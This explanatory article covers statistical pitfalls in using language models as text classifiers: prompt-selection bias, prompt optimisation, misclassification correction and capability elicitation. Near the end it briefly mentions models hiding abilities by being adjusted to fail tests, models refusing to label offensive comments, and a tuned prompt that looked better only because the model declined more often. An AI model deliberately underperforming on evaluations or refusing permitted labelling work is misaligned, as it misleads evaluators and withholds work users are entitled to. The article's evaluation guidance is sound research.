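The correlation between prompts' scores matters because researchers normally test every prompt on the same items. If the sample happens to contain many easy items, all the scores rise together, which doesn't help any one prompt win. Choosing the highest-scoring prompt therefore overstates its accuracy only through chance differences between the prompts.

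Testing the chosen prompt on a fresh test set removes the bias, because the prompt's luck was specific to the first 100 items. Its expected score on 100 new items is 80%. A single test can still be off by 8 points in either direction, but it no longer tends to be too high. The bias can return if the researcher dislikes the result, picks another prompt and tests it on the same new items, because the researcher is then using the test set to choose a prompt.

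Prompts differ in quality, so part of the top-scoring prompt's lead is usually real. Suppose the true accuracies of the 20 prompts vary around 80% with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the errors are independent. With 100 items, the top-scoring prompt will score about 8.4 points above 80% on average, but only 1.7 of those points are real. With 1,000 items, it will score 4.4 points above 80%, of which 3.2 are real. Using the larger development set therefore leads to a better prompt on average and overstates its accuracy less.

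The same bias probably affects the figures from Perez and colleagues. They seem to have identified the "best" prompts by accuracy on the same test items used to score them, about 120 for each kind of fact. If so, some of the 5-to-7-point gap is luck. This bias doesn't affect their finding that the chosen prompt often did worse than average, because they chose that prompt using separate examples.

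### Measuring the overstatement in real searches

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, 2026) tuned prompts for 11 open models on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. When they chose the best prompt and scored it on the same questions, its score averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and the search method. In the worst setting, the average excess was 5.2 points.

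However, their reference is a weighted average over all the shortlisted prompts, not the winner's true accuracy. The weights are nearly equal: if one prompt scores 35% and another 30%, they get weights of about 51% and 49%. Some of the excess is therefore a real advantage of the best prompt over the others. Another method in the same experiment gives a better guide. It picks the winner on one part of the items, scores it on the rest, and averages over ten random splits. Scores from choosing and testing on the same items were only 0.7 to 0.9 points above these averages.

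An evaluator can also estimate how large a gain luck alone would produce. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, do this with predictions they already have:

1. Draw a new test set of the same size at random from the old one, allowing repeats.
2. Compute each prompt's gain over the original prompt on this new set.
3. Subtract the gain that the prompt showed on the actual test set, so that on average no prompt has an advantage.
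4. Record the largest of the remaining gains.
5. Repeat this 4,000 times and average the recorded values.

They applied it to CivilComments, a set of online comments that people have labelled as toxic or not, with Google's Gemma 3 12B as the classifier. They divided most of the comments into eight groups by the identity mentioned, such as a religion or race, and looked at the group with the lowest accuracy. The best of 36 prompts raised this lowest accuracy by 1.9 points, but luck alone would have raised it by 2.7. The best gain in accuracy over the whole test set was 0.7 points, while luck alone would have produced a gain of 0.8.

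The result was different on MultiNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence contradicts another. The best prompt raised Gemma's accuracy on the hardest genre by 3.8 points. Chance alone would have raised it by 1.4, so at least some of the improvement was real.

### How automatic prompt optimisation works

Software can now write candidate prompts as well as test them. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical procedure, which splits 100 to 300 labelled examples equally into a training set for finding errors and a validation set for choosing prompts.

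1. Run a starting prompt on the training set and collect the items it gets wrong.
2. Give a language model the prompt and these errors, and ask it to propose several revised prompts.
3. Score the revised prompts on the validation set.
4. Keep the best one and return to step 1, for up to three rounds.
5. Run the final prompt on a separate test set.

In the promise task, the starting prompt might not mention conditional offers. The errors could then include "Count me in for 20 as long as nobody backs out", and the language model might generate the rule that conditional offers count as promises. This would be a useful instruction derived from a few labels. But the search could also produce a rule that fits only two mislabelled messages, so the validation set has to contain items that weren't used to generate the rules.

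*GEPA* (2025) presents one of the leading current methods. GEPA records how the model handled a sample of items, including its reasoning, and has a language model describe what went wrong before it proposes a new prompt. It drops a prompt only if another does at least as well on every item and better on at least one, so a prompt with a middling average can stay if it handles items that the others miss. Later proposals combine lessons from the prompts it keeps.

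In Chen (2026), *Simplicity Goes Far*, GEPA raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 51.1 to 62.5 on six benchmarks, none of which is ordinary text classification. The gains ranged from 2.0 points on a test of following precise instructions to 23.0 points on questions that require looking up several documents.

Chen also tested classification, using Gemma 1.1 7B, a small model from 2024. The test compared StablePrompt, an optimiser that trains its prompt-writing model by reinforcement learning, with a much simpler search. In the simple search, an untrained prompt writer saw randomly chosen examples, proposed prompts, and kept those that scored best. It averaged 77.1 on six standard language-understanding tasks, while StablePrompt averaged 76.7 at about three times the cost. Proposing and selecting prompts may therefore provide most of the benefit for classification.

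Chen acknowledges that the absolute scores in this comparison are too high. Following StablePrompt's practice, Chen reports the best test score among five finalists, and so uses the test set to help choose the winner. Because Chen does this for both methods, it should have little effect on the difference between them.

A small change in accuracy can also hide many changed answers. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) reports optimisation runs tested on 49 items from a legal task, deciding whether evidence is hearsay. The number of correct answers changed by only one, but 13 to 17 items switched between right and wrong.

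### When optimisation is close to a coin flip

Çelebi and Penczynski point to a less encouraging result from *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Zhang, Wang and colleagues ran six optimisation methods three times on each of four tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, a mid-priced Anthropic model. Each run used 20 training questions, about 100 candidate prompts and 100 separate test questions. In 49% of the 72 runs, the optimised prompt scored below a plain zero-shot prompt.

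The tasks were judging responses, holding a chat and summarising articles, so the figure doesn't apply directly to text classification. It also doesn't mean that optimisation did much damage, because if the new prompts were about as good as the plain one, chance would put roughly half of them below it.

The exception was one of the judging tasks, where all six methods beat the plain prompt on average and the best raised the score from 68.0 to 74.8. The successful prompts asked for a structured assessment in a fixed format, which the model could produce but didn't use by default. If none of the 18 runs on this task fell below the plain prompt, about 35 of the 54 runs on the other three tasks did, or 65%. On those tasks, the best method gained only 0.6 to 1.1 points.

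Before running a full search, Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest comparing 10 to 20 candidate prompts with the plain prompt on 20 questions, and optimising if the best candidate leads by more than 2 points. This is a poor test for a classifier, because with 20 right-or-wrong items, one extra correct answer adds 5 points. By the formula above, if the prompts were equally good, with 80% accuracy and a correlation of 0.5, the best candidate would lead by about 10 to 12 points from luck alone. The lead would therefore exceed the 2-point threshold almost every time. The check may work better on tasks with graded scores, which can vary less from question to question.

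Çelebi and Penczynski say the room for improvement is shrinking in classification too. Their results with detailed codebooks support this, but one-line descriptions still left plenty of room. An optimiser might use labelled errors to recover some of the information those descriptions leave out, though they didn't test one.

The strongest models may also gain less from prompt optimization on other kinds of task. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) found that none of the methods tested raised the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on chess puzzles.

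### Training a classifier on the same labels

A researcher who has hundreds of labels for choosing a prompt could use them to train a conventional classifier instead. Perez and colleagues argue that researchers should compare a tuned few-shot method with such a classifier, using the same total number of labels for each.

Buckmann and Hill (2025), in *Improving text classification*, a Bank of England working paper, show how little training data such a classifier can need. They put each text in a prompt that states the task, run it through Llama 2 7B, and take the 4,096 numbers in the model's last layer instead of its written answer. They then fit a logistic regression to these numbers:

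P(class 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a₀ + a·v))

Here v is the list of 4,096 numbers, and the training labels determine the weights a and the constant a₀. A penalty on large weights limits overfitting, which would otherwise be severe with so many weights and so few examples. The language model doesn't change, so training takes little compute.

On 17 tasks with two to four classes, this method averaged 69% accuracy with 10 labels, 75% with 30, 80% with 100 and 83% with 400. GPT-4 with a zero-shot prompt averaged 77%.

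The average makes the small model look stronger than it was on most tasks. With 100 labels, it beat GPT-4 on only six of the 17. Much of its lead came from two datasets, where it scored 97% against 72% on recognising clickbait and 77% against 47% on classifying attitudes to atheism. Without those two, GPT-4 would have been ahead by about half a point. GPT-4's score of 47% on a three-class task suggests that the prompt didn't convey what the annotators meant by the labels, and a tuned prompt might have fixed that.

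GPT-4 had used no labels, so this is not the equal comparison that Perez and colleagues ask for. Buckmann and Hill also ran a fairer comparison, giving Llama 2 7B two, three or five demonstrations per class and training the logistic regression on the same number of examples. Few-shot prompting was consistently better on two of six datasets. But they did not tune the demonstrations or test GPT-4, so we don't know how a strong model would have done with a prompt tuned on 100 labels.

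Buckmann and Hill's best argument for training a small classifier is that anyone who tests a zero-shot prompt carefully already has enough labels to train one. A careful test needs many labels because if a classifier scores 75% on 100 items, the 95% confidence interval is 18 points wide, and with 250 items it is still 11 points wide. With cross-validation, the evaluator can use the same labels to train and test the small classifier. With up to 400 labels, the trained classifier clearly beat GPT-4 on seven of the 17 tasks and clearly lost to it on three.

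The 2026 comparisons by Wu and colleagues and by Šuppa and Kopčan don't show conclusively that prompting is better, even though current models are much stronger than GPT-4, which dates from 2023.

A researcher with 600 labeled examples can use 350 to build a prompt, train a logistic regression on the same 350, and compare the two classifiers on the 250 test items. Adding the regression takes little extra work.

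### When the model changes

People who change models may need to keep using a tuned prompt, but Voronov and colleagues found that a template that suits one model often doesn't suit another. Marchenko and Somov optimised prompts for Gemma, and four of these significantly improved its accuracy on its hardest group. They then ran those four prompts unchanged on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B, and none of the gains held on either model. One prompt for MultiNLI did significantly worse than the original prompt on both models, and another did significantly worse on GPT-4o-mini.

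Luck in selecting the prompts can't explain this loss, because it would only make a gain shrink towards zero. Marchenko and Somov conclude that the search had fitted the prompts to Gemma's particular errors.

Other prompts transferred fairly well to different models. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) reports that prompts tuned on DeepSeek-V3 usually also improved results on Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1, though the gains were generally smaller and in a few cases results got worse. In *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation* (2025), prompts tuned on GPT-3.5-turbo still beat the default prompts by 1.3 to 3.3% on GPT-4o.

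The difference may come from what the search added to the prompt. The rule that conditional offers count as promises applies to any model, but an instruction to call a comment toxic only when certain may correct one model's bias and worsen another's. Marchenko and Somov have some evidence for this. Across 25 optimised prompts, the effects on accuracy for the weaker of the two classes, toxic or harmless, had a correlation of only 0.28 between Gemma and GPT-4o-mini.

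A new model may also interpret the same instructions differently. OpenAI's guide to GPT-4.1, quoted in *Prompt Migration* (2025), warns that prompts optimised for other models may not work immediately with GPT-4.1, because it follows instructions more closely and is less likely to infer unstated rules.

Tuning again on the new model doesn't always help. On GPT-4o, further optimisation with a common method often eroded the gains carried over from the old prompts, because early revisions overwrote useful instructions. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes moving a question-answering system from Claude 3 Haiku to Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. The old prompt worked surprisingly well on the new model, and neither manual nor automatic changes clearly improved it. Some automatically tuned prompts made fewer errors on the main test set, but only because the model declined to answer more often.

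The safest course is to keep the original plain prompt and run it beside the tuned one whenever the model changes. This costs little; Marchenko and Somov spent less than $2.50 per benchmark to test the relevant prompts on a second model. Providers can change a hosted model without changing its name, so an occasional rerun is worthwhile even when the model appears unchanged.

### When the data change

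Tuned prompts can also fail on new data, even with the same model. In the move to Nova 2 Lite, the automatically tuned prompts lowered accuracy on a second set of questions. The example orders that Li and colleagues found to work well on one dataset did not help on another.

Marchenko and Somov's MultiNLI experiment gives partial evidence about a milder shift. The optimisers drew their training examples from only some of the ten genres, not including the hardest, although the validation set covered all ten. Of the 22 optimised prompts, 17 significantly improved accuracy over the whole test set, but only two did so on the hardest genre. This contrast probably exaggerates the loss, because the hardest genre had only about 500 of the 4,991 test items, and small gains are harder to detect in a smaller sample.

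A change in the proportions of the classes can make the chosen prompt a poor one, even if the texts themselves look the same. A prompt that scored best on a development set with equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments may flag too many comments on a site where 2% are toxic. Suppose it catches 90% of toxic comments and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. Its accuracy is 90% on both the development set and the site, but in 1,000 comments from the site it will flag 18 toxic ones and 98 harmless ones. A stricter prompt that scored lower on the development set could easily be better for the site, but researchers could only find this out by labelling a sample of the site's comments.

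## When classification errors change a study's conclusion

A moderator needs the right label on each comment, but many researchers only want a number, such as the share of comments that are toxic or the difference between two groups. Classification errors usually don't average out in that number, even in a large sample, because a classifier rarely makes equally many errors in each direction.

### How 10% becomes 18%

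Suppose 100 of 1,000 comments are toxic, and a classifier correctly labels 90% of the toxic comments and 90% of the harmless ones. It flags 90 of the 100 toxic comments, but also 90 of the 900 harmless ones. It therefore flags 180 comments, or 18%, when only 10% are toxic.

The problem gets worse as the class gets rarer. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives the example of a class that makes up 0.1% of items. A classifier that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest is about 99.9% accurate, but the measured share is 90% too high.

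A simple correction can recover the true share. It needs the classifier's sensitivity (Se), the proportion of class members it finds, and its specificity (Sp), the proportion of non-members it leaves alone. If the true share is θ, the measured share p is

p = Se × θ + (1 − Sp) × (1 − θ)

The first term counts the correct detections and the second counts the false ones. Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

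In the example, the corrected estimate is (0.18 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.08 / 0.80 = 10%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models that judge other models' outputs.

The correction sometimes gives a negative share, which is impossible. If the measured share were 8% with the same error rates, the corrected share would be −2.5%. This happens whenever the measured share is below the false positive rate (*A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability*, 2024). A negative result can come from chance in a small sample, or from error rates that don't apply to the texts in question.

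It also can't help when a classifier flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a language model that checked automated transaction agents for faults and found only about a fifth of the known fault patterns. When such a checker flags 0% of cases, the true rate could be almost anything, and only human labels can narrow it down.

### Comparing two groups

Many studies compare shares between groups instead of estimating a single share. If the classifier has the same error rates in both groups, the measured difference equals the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), as the drug discovery paper *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026) shows. If sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, true shares of 10% and 20% would be measured as 18% and 26%, so the gap would shrink from 10 points to 8 but keep its direction.

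Classification errors distort a comparison more when their rates differ between the groups. Suppose a researcher compares toxicity on a gardening forum and a football forum, where people swear more without being toxic. On both forums, 10% of comments are toxic, but the classifier wrongly flags 10% of harmless comments on the gardening forum and 15% on the football forum.

| | Gardening | Football |
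|---|---|---|
| True share | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| Specificity | 90% | 85% |
| Measured share | 18.0% | 22.5% |
| Corrected with average error rates | 7.1% | 12.9% |
| Corrected with each forum's own rates | 10.0% | 10.0% |

With 1,000 comments from each forum, the measured difference of 4.5 points is statistically significant (p is about 0.01), although the true difference is zero. Collecting more comments only makes the false finding look more certain. Classification errors can also reverse the direction of a difference. If 12% of the gardening comments were toxic, the classifier would report 19.6%, still below the rate it reports for the football forum.

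Correcting both forums with the same average error rates widens the false gap from 4.5 to 5.8 points. The researcher has to estimate the error rates separately for each forum, so one overall accuracy figure isn't enough.

### How well researchers know the error rates

Researchers estimate sensitivity and specificity from a validation sample, a set of texts that both people and the classifier have labelled. Small samples give poor estimates, especially for rare classes. A random sample of 100 comments would contain about ten toxic ones. Even if the classifier's error rates are the same for all comments, the corrected share would have a standard error of about 3.8 percentage points. The share of toxic comments among the 100 human labels has a standard error of 3.0 points, so in this case the human labels alone give a more precise estimate than the correction does.

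The uncertainty is larger still for a comparison. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected two conditions of an interactive language-model test separately, and the corrected difference could lie anywhere from −14.6 to +19.7 points. If each measured share could be off by five points, only one of three comparisons examined in the paper would be sure to keep its direction.

Researchers often have to assume that error rates measured in one group also apply to another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a language model to judge whether pairs of comments from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. In the validation sample, the model had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%, but the sample contained no pairs in which both reviewers were human. The paper applied the same error rates to those pairs and acknowledges that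 this assumption is untested.

Published studies often do much less validation than this. For *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) searched eight leading social science journals and found 27 papers, published between 2022 and late 2025, that used language models to measure social concepts. These papers contained 50 measurement tasks, eight of which had no reported validation. Some validation samples were tiny, such as 50 out of 68,000 posts. If 10% of posts belong to a class, a sample of 50 posts would include about five from that class. A classifier that misses 45% of the class would still find all five about one time in 20.

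### How often the conclusion changes

The forum example shows what can go wrong, but not how often it does. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested this on a large scale in September 2025. By "LLM hacking" they mean reaching a wrong conclusion because of the choice of model, prompt or settings, whether by accident or on purpose. Their experiment had four steps:

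1. Collect 37 annotation tasks with human labels from 21 datasets, such as judging the stance of tweets or the economic ideology of British party manifestos.
2. Have 18 models label the texts, using five to seven prompts per task. This produced 13 million labels.
3. Split the texts into two groups in many ways, such as Conservative and Labour manifestos, to get 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups.
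4. Test each hypothesis with the human labels and again with each set of machine labels, and compare the conclusions.

The test was a logistic regression,

log-odds of the class = α + βx

where x is 0 for one group and 1 for the other. If β differs significantly from zero, the test finds a difference between the groups. Baumann and colleagues treated the result from the human labels as the truth. A Type I error is then a difference that only the machine labels show, and a Type II error is one that only the human labels show. In a Type S error, both sets of labels show a significant difference but in opposite directions.

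They define the overall risk as

risk = (Type I rate + Type II rate + Type S rate) / 2

The Type I rate covers hypotheses with no difference in the human labels, and the other two cover hypotheses with a difference. Dividing by two gives both kinds equal weight. The rates are averages over all prompts, so the risk estimates how often an honest researcher who picks a reasonable prompt would reach the wrong conclusion. The table shows the results in percent for four models and for labels assigned at random.

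| Labels from | Type I | Type II | Type S | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3 | 31.7 | 4.3 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 26.9 | 32.4 | 4.2 | 31.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.3 | 37.0 | 6.9 | 36.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.8 | 59.1 | 15.7 | 50.3 |
| Random choice | 8.0 | 93.0 | 4.3 | 52.6 |

The strongest models therefore led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of hypotheses and the smallest for about half, hardly better than random labels. But larger models improved mainly by missing fewer real differences. GPT-4o produced false positives about as often as a 1-billion-parameter model and three times as often as random labels. Random errors affect both groups alike and tend to hide differences, so the extra false positives probably come from error rates that differ between groups, as in the forum example.

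High accuracy didn't prevent wrong conclusions. In a task on schoolchildren's essays about their future lives, some combinations of model and prompt had an F1 of 0.93 but a 50% risk of a wrong conclusion. The risk also varied widely between tasks, from about 5% for recognising humour to over 65% for some models classifying the ideology or framing of tweets. Even when a model's labels showed a real difference in the right direction, the estimated size of that difference was off by 40 to 77% on average.

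### How far to trust the 31%

Some of these "wrong" conclusions result from small differences near the cut-off for significance. If the human labels give p = 0.04 and the machine labels give p = 0.06, this counts as an error even though the two estimates may be almost the same. False positives were most common, at close to 70%, when the human labels had only just failed to show a significant difference. Baumann and colleagues also tested whether the two estimates of β differed significantly from each other. For GPT-4o, they did in 61% of the cases where the conclusions disagreed. The remaining 39% may partly reflect the arbitrary cut-off at 0.05. Card makes the same point in *Language Model Hacking*, a reply to the study.

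Card also has doubts about the hypotheses. About half came from the datasets' own information about the texts, but Baumann and colleagues generated the rest automatically, for example by splitting texts by length or by whether they contain a certain word. A word such as "Trump" can influence how a model labels a tweet, which would make unequal error rates more likely than in a typical study. However, researchers do sometimes compare texts that mention a politician with texts that don't.

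Card suggests making more use of random splits, which the study included but didn't analyse separately. If a computer divides the texts at random, any difference between the groups is due to chance, so the false positive rate would not depend on whether the human labels are correct. This would be a useful check, but it would miss the problem in the forum example, because random groups have the same error rates on average and real groups may not.

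The human labels are another weak point, because a strong model may sometimes be right where the annotators were wrong. Like Çelebi and Penczynski, Baumann and colleagues dropped texts on which annotators disagreed, so the remaining texts are easier to classify than those in a real study. This filtering also weakens Baumann and colleagues' finding that human agreement doesn't predict risk. After it, most tasks for which they could measure agreement had perfect agreement, which leaves little variation to compare with the risk.

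In a separate study, Eddie Yang and colleagues found a similar amount of disagreement when they relabelled data from 14 political science papers with 15 language models. The new labels changed the original conclusions 37% of the time, according to *LLM Annotation Evaluation*, a set of reading notes on the study.

The 31% figure may not hold for the models of late 2026, which are far stronger than the best models in the experiment, such as GPT-4o. Even GPT 5.4, with a full codebook and examples, agreed with annotators on only 82 to 88% of messages in Çelebi and Penczynski's experiments. At that level of agreement, the measured share of a rare class can still be badly wrong.

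### Choosing a prompt for its result

The risk concerns wrong conclusions that researchers reach by accident. Baumann and colleagues also measured feasibility, the proportion of hypotheses for which at least one combination of model and prompt gives a particular wrong conclusion. Feasibility shows how often a dishonest researcher could reach that conclusion by trying every combination and reporting only one that gives it.

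| What the researcher wants | Any of 18 models | Seven strongest models |
|---|---|---|
| A difference where the human labels show none | 94.4% | 69.7% |
| No difference where they show one | 98.1% | 68.1% |
| A difference in the opposite direction | 68% | 20% |

These figures are much higher than 31% because the researcher gets many attempts. Seven models with five prompts each give 35 combinations. Even if each combination had the usual 5% chance of a false positive, 35 independent attempts would have an 83% chance of producing at least one. The real attempts aren't independent, since all the models label the same texts, but the feasibility figures still depend on how many combinations the study tried and would be higher with more prompts.

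Picking the most accurate prompt on a development set inflates its score, which a fresh test set reveals. Picking a prompt for its p-value is harder to detect because that prompt may be as accurate as the others. Requiring two prompts for the same strong model to give the same false positive lowered the feasibility of producing one only from 69.7% to 59.0%. Publishing the choice of model and prompt before seeing any results (preregistration) is a stronger safeguard.

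### Why prompts seem to explain almost nothing

Baumann and colleagues also report that prompt engineering explained less than 1% of the variation in risk. This seems to contradict the feasibility results, which show that changing the prompt can reverse a conclusion.

The two results are compatible because the first is about averages. Suppose a researcher tests 100 hypotheses with two prompts. Prompt A gives the wrong conclusion for hypotheses 1 to 30, and prompt B for hypotheses 31 to 60. Each prompt is wrong 30% of the time, so the choice of prompt explains none of the variation in risk. But it determines whether the conclusion is right for 60 of the 100 hypotheses.

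The statistic is also limited because the regression behind it included only two facts about each prompt: whether it contained examples and whether it was short or detailed. The regression left out differences between individual wordings, although the gap in F1 between the best and worst wording averaged more than 10 points. It also included F1 as a separate factor, so if a better prompt reduced the risk by making the labels more accurate, the regression would attribute most of that effect to F1.

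Together, the factors explained only 15% of the variation in whether a conclusion was wrong. Whether a test had found a significant difference explained the most, followed by the task.

Baumann and colleagues recommend detailed prompts with examples, but their regression barely supports this. Prompts without examples had a risk 0.3 percentage points higher than prompts with them. Short prompts had a risk 0.2 points lower than detailed ones, although the paper's text says the opposite. Yang (2025) also reports that adding examples improved reliability only slightly and that the benefit soon levelled off. Examples can still help on a particular task, as they did for promises, but the labels still need to be checked.

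### A hundred human labels or thousands of machine labels

Baumann and colleagues avoided false positives most reliably when they discarded the machine labels. With 100 human labels per task and no machine labels, the false positive rate was about 10%, compared with 30 to 38% when they used machine labels without correction, whether or not they mixed in some human ones. With 1,000 human labels alone, the overall risk fell to about 20%, lower than with any method that used a language model.

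A small sample can miss real differences. Suppose 10% of comments on one forum are toxic and 20% on another. With 50 human labels from each, a standard test would detect the difference only about 30% of the time. With 1,000 machine labels from each and the error rates of the first example, it would detect the difference about 99% of the time, provided the error rates are the same on both forums.

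Regression corrections try to combine the two kinds of label. The best-known method, design-based supervised learning, comes from *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami and colleagues, 2023). The researcher has people label a random sample of the texts, and then replaces every text's label with

ỹ = g + (R / π) × (y − g)

Here y is the human label, g is the prediction based on the machine label, π is the chance that a text enters the human sample, and R is 1 if the text enters that sample and 0 if not.

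In the first example, half of the flagged comments are really toxic, so g is 0.5 for a flagged comment. If people label one comment in ten, π is 0.1. A flagged comment outside the human sample keeps the value 0.5. If it is in the sample, its value becomes 0.5 + 10 × 0.5 = 5.5 if it is toxic and 0.5 − 10 × 0.5 = −4.5 if it is harmless. Over many random samples, a toxic comment averages 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 5.5 = 1, which is the correct label, and a harmless comment averages 0. The method therefore removes the bias even if the classifier's errors differ between groups. It also adds random variation, since a few comments now have values as extreme as 5.5 or −4.5.

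Baumann and colleagues found this trade-off in practice. Design-based supervised learning greatly reduced false positives, and a related method, confidence-driven inference, lowered their rate to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But the corrections raised the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points compared with an uncorrected mix of labels. Baumann and colleagues called the corrections "largely ineffective" in the first version of their paper, but wrote in a later version that they can restore valid inference, though with more missed differences. Yang reports that the corrections need at least 600 to 1,000 human labels to be worthwhile.

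Card finds these results puzzling, because in theory a correction should usually do better than the human labels alone. Card also argues that it is unfair to compare its standard errors with those of uncorrected machine labels, which look precise only because they ignore systematic error. That seems right, but the possible gain over human labels is often modest. For estimating a share, unlimited machine labels can at best make each human label worth

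1 / (1 − r²)

labels, where r is the correlation between the human and machine labels. In the first example r is about 0.62, so 100 human labels become worth about 164. Estimating the prediction g from so few labels uses up some of that gain. If the classifier wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless comments instead of 10%, the same 100 labels would be worth about 500. Corrections could therefore become much more useful as models improve.

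A researcher can also get more from the human labels by choosing carefully which texts to check. In a large collection with the error rates of the first example, checking 200 comments at random gives the share of toxic comments with a standard error of 2.1 points. Checking 100 flagged and 100 unflagged comments reduces it to 1.3 points. The estimate is then

θ = (share flagged × share of those that are toxic) + (share unflagged × share of those that are toxic)

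or 0.18 × 0.50 + 0.82 × 0.012 = 10%. For a comparison, the researcher would do this separately in each group. Baumann and colleagues found little benefit from more elaborate sampling, such as choosing texts on which the model was unsure, so the gain may be smaller for common classes or more complicated analyses.

All of these methods treat the human labels as correct. If annotators misread harmless swearing on the football forum as toxic, a correction will reproduce their mistake. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) extends the regression correction to imperfect human labels. If two people label each text without seeing the machine's answer, researchers can at least measure how often the two disagree.

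## What a score from a tuned prompt shows about a model

Evaluators use classification scores to draw conclusions about the model itself, as well as about the texts it classifies. The usual mistake is to conclude more about the model than the score supports. Suppose a researcher tries 40 prompts on a model, and the best one separates promises from empty talk with 92% accuracy on fresh test messages. If the researcher reports that "the model detects promises with 92% accuracy", readers could take it to mean several things that the researcher hasn't tested.

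### Four claims about a model

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model can do the task with some prompt | One prompt that works on items nobody used to choose it, and that doesn't contain the answers |
| It can do the task with an ordinary prompt | The average score over prompts that typical users would write, fixed before anyone sees the results |
| It does the task reliably | Repeated runs and several wordings, on texts from the intended use, with the labels compared item by item |
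| It is better than another model | Both models' results on the same items, after the same effort to find a good prompt for each |

The 92% shows only that some prompt works. The other claims can turn out differently, as in these invented results for two models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the best of 40 prompts | 92% | 88% |
| Average accuracy with ten ordinary prompts | 74% | 85% |
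| Messages labelled correctly with all ten | 51% | 77% |

Model B leads Model A by 11 points when both are given ordinary prompts, but A leads by 4 when both prompts are tuned. A researcher who tunes only A's prompt would report a 7-point lead for A. Someone who plans to write a single prompt and use it without tuning should choose B.

A prompt can also supply too much of the answer. If it listed every test message with its label, the model could score 100% by copying, and the score would reflect what the prompt's author knew. Rules drawn from hundreds of labelled errors are a milder case. It therefore matters how much knowledge and effort it took to get the right answers from the model, as well as whether it can give them. Someone who only needs a working classifier can ignore the effort, but ignoring it in a comparison makes a model that needed 40 attempts look the same as one that needed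 a single plain request.

Few-shot prompts partly solve this problem. Giving every model the same few examples takes no special cleverness, so each model gets roughly equal help. The help isn't exactly equal because different models do best with different templates.

*DSPy* (2023), which introduced a framework for building and tuning prompts automatically, argues that asking how models compare on a test is too vague unless the question also names the program that calls the model and the strategy used to tune that program. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, similarly include the prompting technique and the model's version, settings, tools and token budget in their description of an evaluation. On this view, a score describes a model in a particular setup.

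### The argument for searching hard

Elicitation is the effort made, by prompting or other means, to get a model to show what it can do. It matters most to safety evaluators, who want to know whether a model could, for example, help someone carry out a cyberattack. Their case for putting a lot of effort into it goes roughly like this:

1. A poor prompt can hide an ability that the model has.
2. After release, users may find better prompts than the evaluator did.
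3. Missing a dangerous ability is worse than overestimating one.
4. Evaluators should therefore search hard for good prompts before they conclude that a model lacks an ability.

Good evidence shows that a prompt can make a model score below its ability, as the standard few-shot prompt did for GPT-5.4 on contract clauses. A low score therefore doesn't establish an upper limit on what a model can do. Trying more prompts makes undetected ability less likely but can't rule it out, since the failure of 40 prompts is little evidence of how a very different one would perform.

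Whether users will find better prompts depends on who they are. A popular model has far more users than any evaluator has staff, and those users can keep trying prompts for months. But most of them won't have the labelled items that a systematic search needs.

Whether it is worse to overestimate or underestimate a model depends on the decision that the evaluation informs. Someone deciding whether a model is safe to release can reasonably worry more about underestimating what it can do. For a charity that wants to find urgent messages among thousands of emails, overestimating the classifier is worse, because people could be left without help. It therefore needs to know how the model performs with the prompt that the charity will use.

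### How METR and the AI Security Institute approach elicitation

In March 2024, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, published example guidelines for elicitation. They were meant to help evaluators estimate what a model could do with a moderate amount of further effort, without having to do all that work themselves. METR gave three reasons for estimating this. People might modify a model that was stolen or openly released. Even without modification, it's hard to put a limit on what clever prompting and tools can achieve. A developer might also have adjusted the model to fail the particular tests while keeping most of the underlying ability.

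METR's evaluators first improve the model's performance on development tasks, and then run it on separate test tasks. They sort the failures into three kinds and treat each differently. METR wrote the guidelines for agents that carry out long tasks on a computer, but the categories also make sense for a classifier:

| Kind of failure | Example for a classifier | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|---|
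| Spurious | The model refuses to label an offensive comment, or the parser misses a label in bold type | Fixes it, even if it first appears in the test |
| Real | The model misreads sarcasm despite clear instructions | Tries to fix it on the development tasks, but counts any that remain in the test |
| Trade-off | A rule against false alarms makes the model miss real cases | Either fixes it wherever it appears, or fixes it in development and counts what remains |

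METR allows evaluators to handle a spurious failure by fixing the problem and rerunning the task, or by counting the run as a success. Counting it as a success can overstate a classifier's accuracy. Suppose a model labels 60 comments correctly and 20 wrongly, and refuses to label another 20. Counting the refusals as successes would raise its accuracy from 60% to 80%. But the model was right on only 75% of the comments it labeled, so rerunning the refused comments after fixing the problem would probably give an overall accuracy of about 75%.

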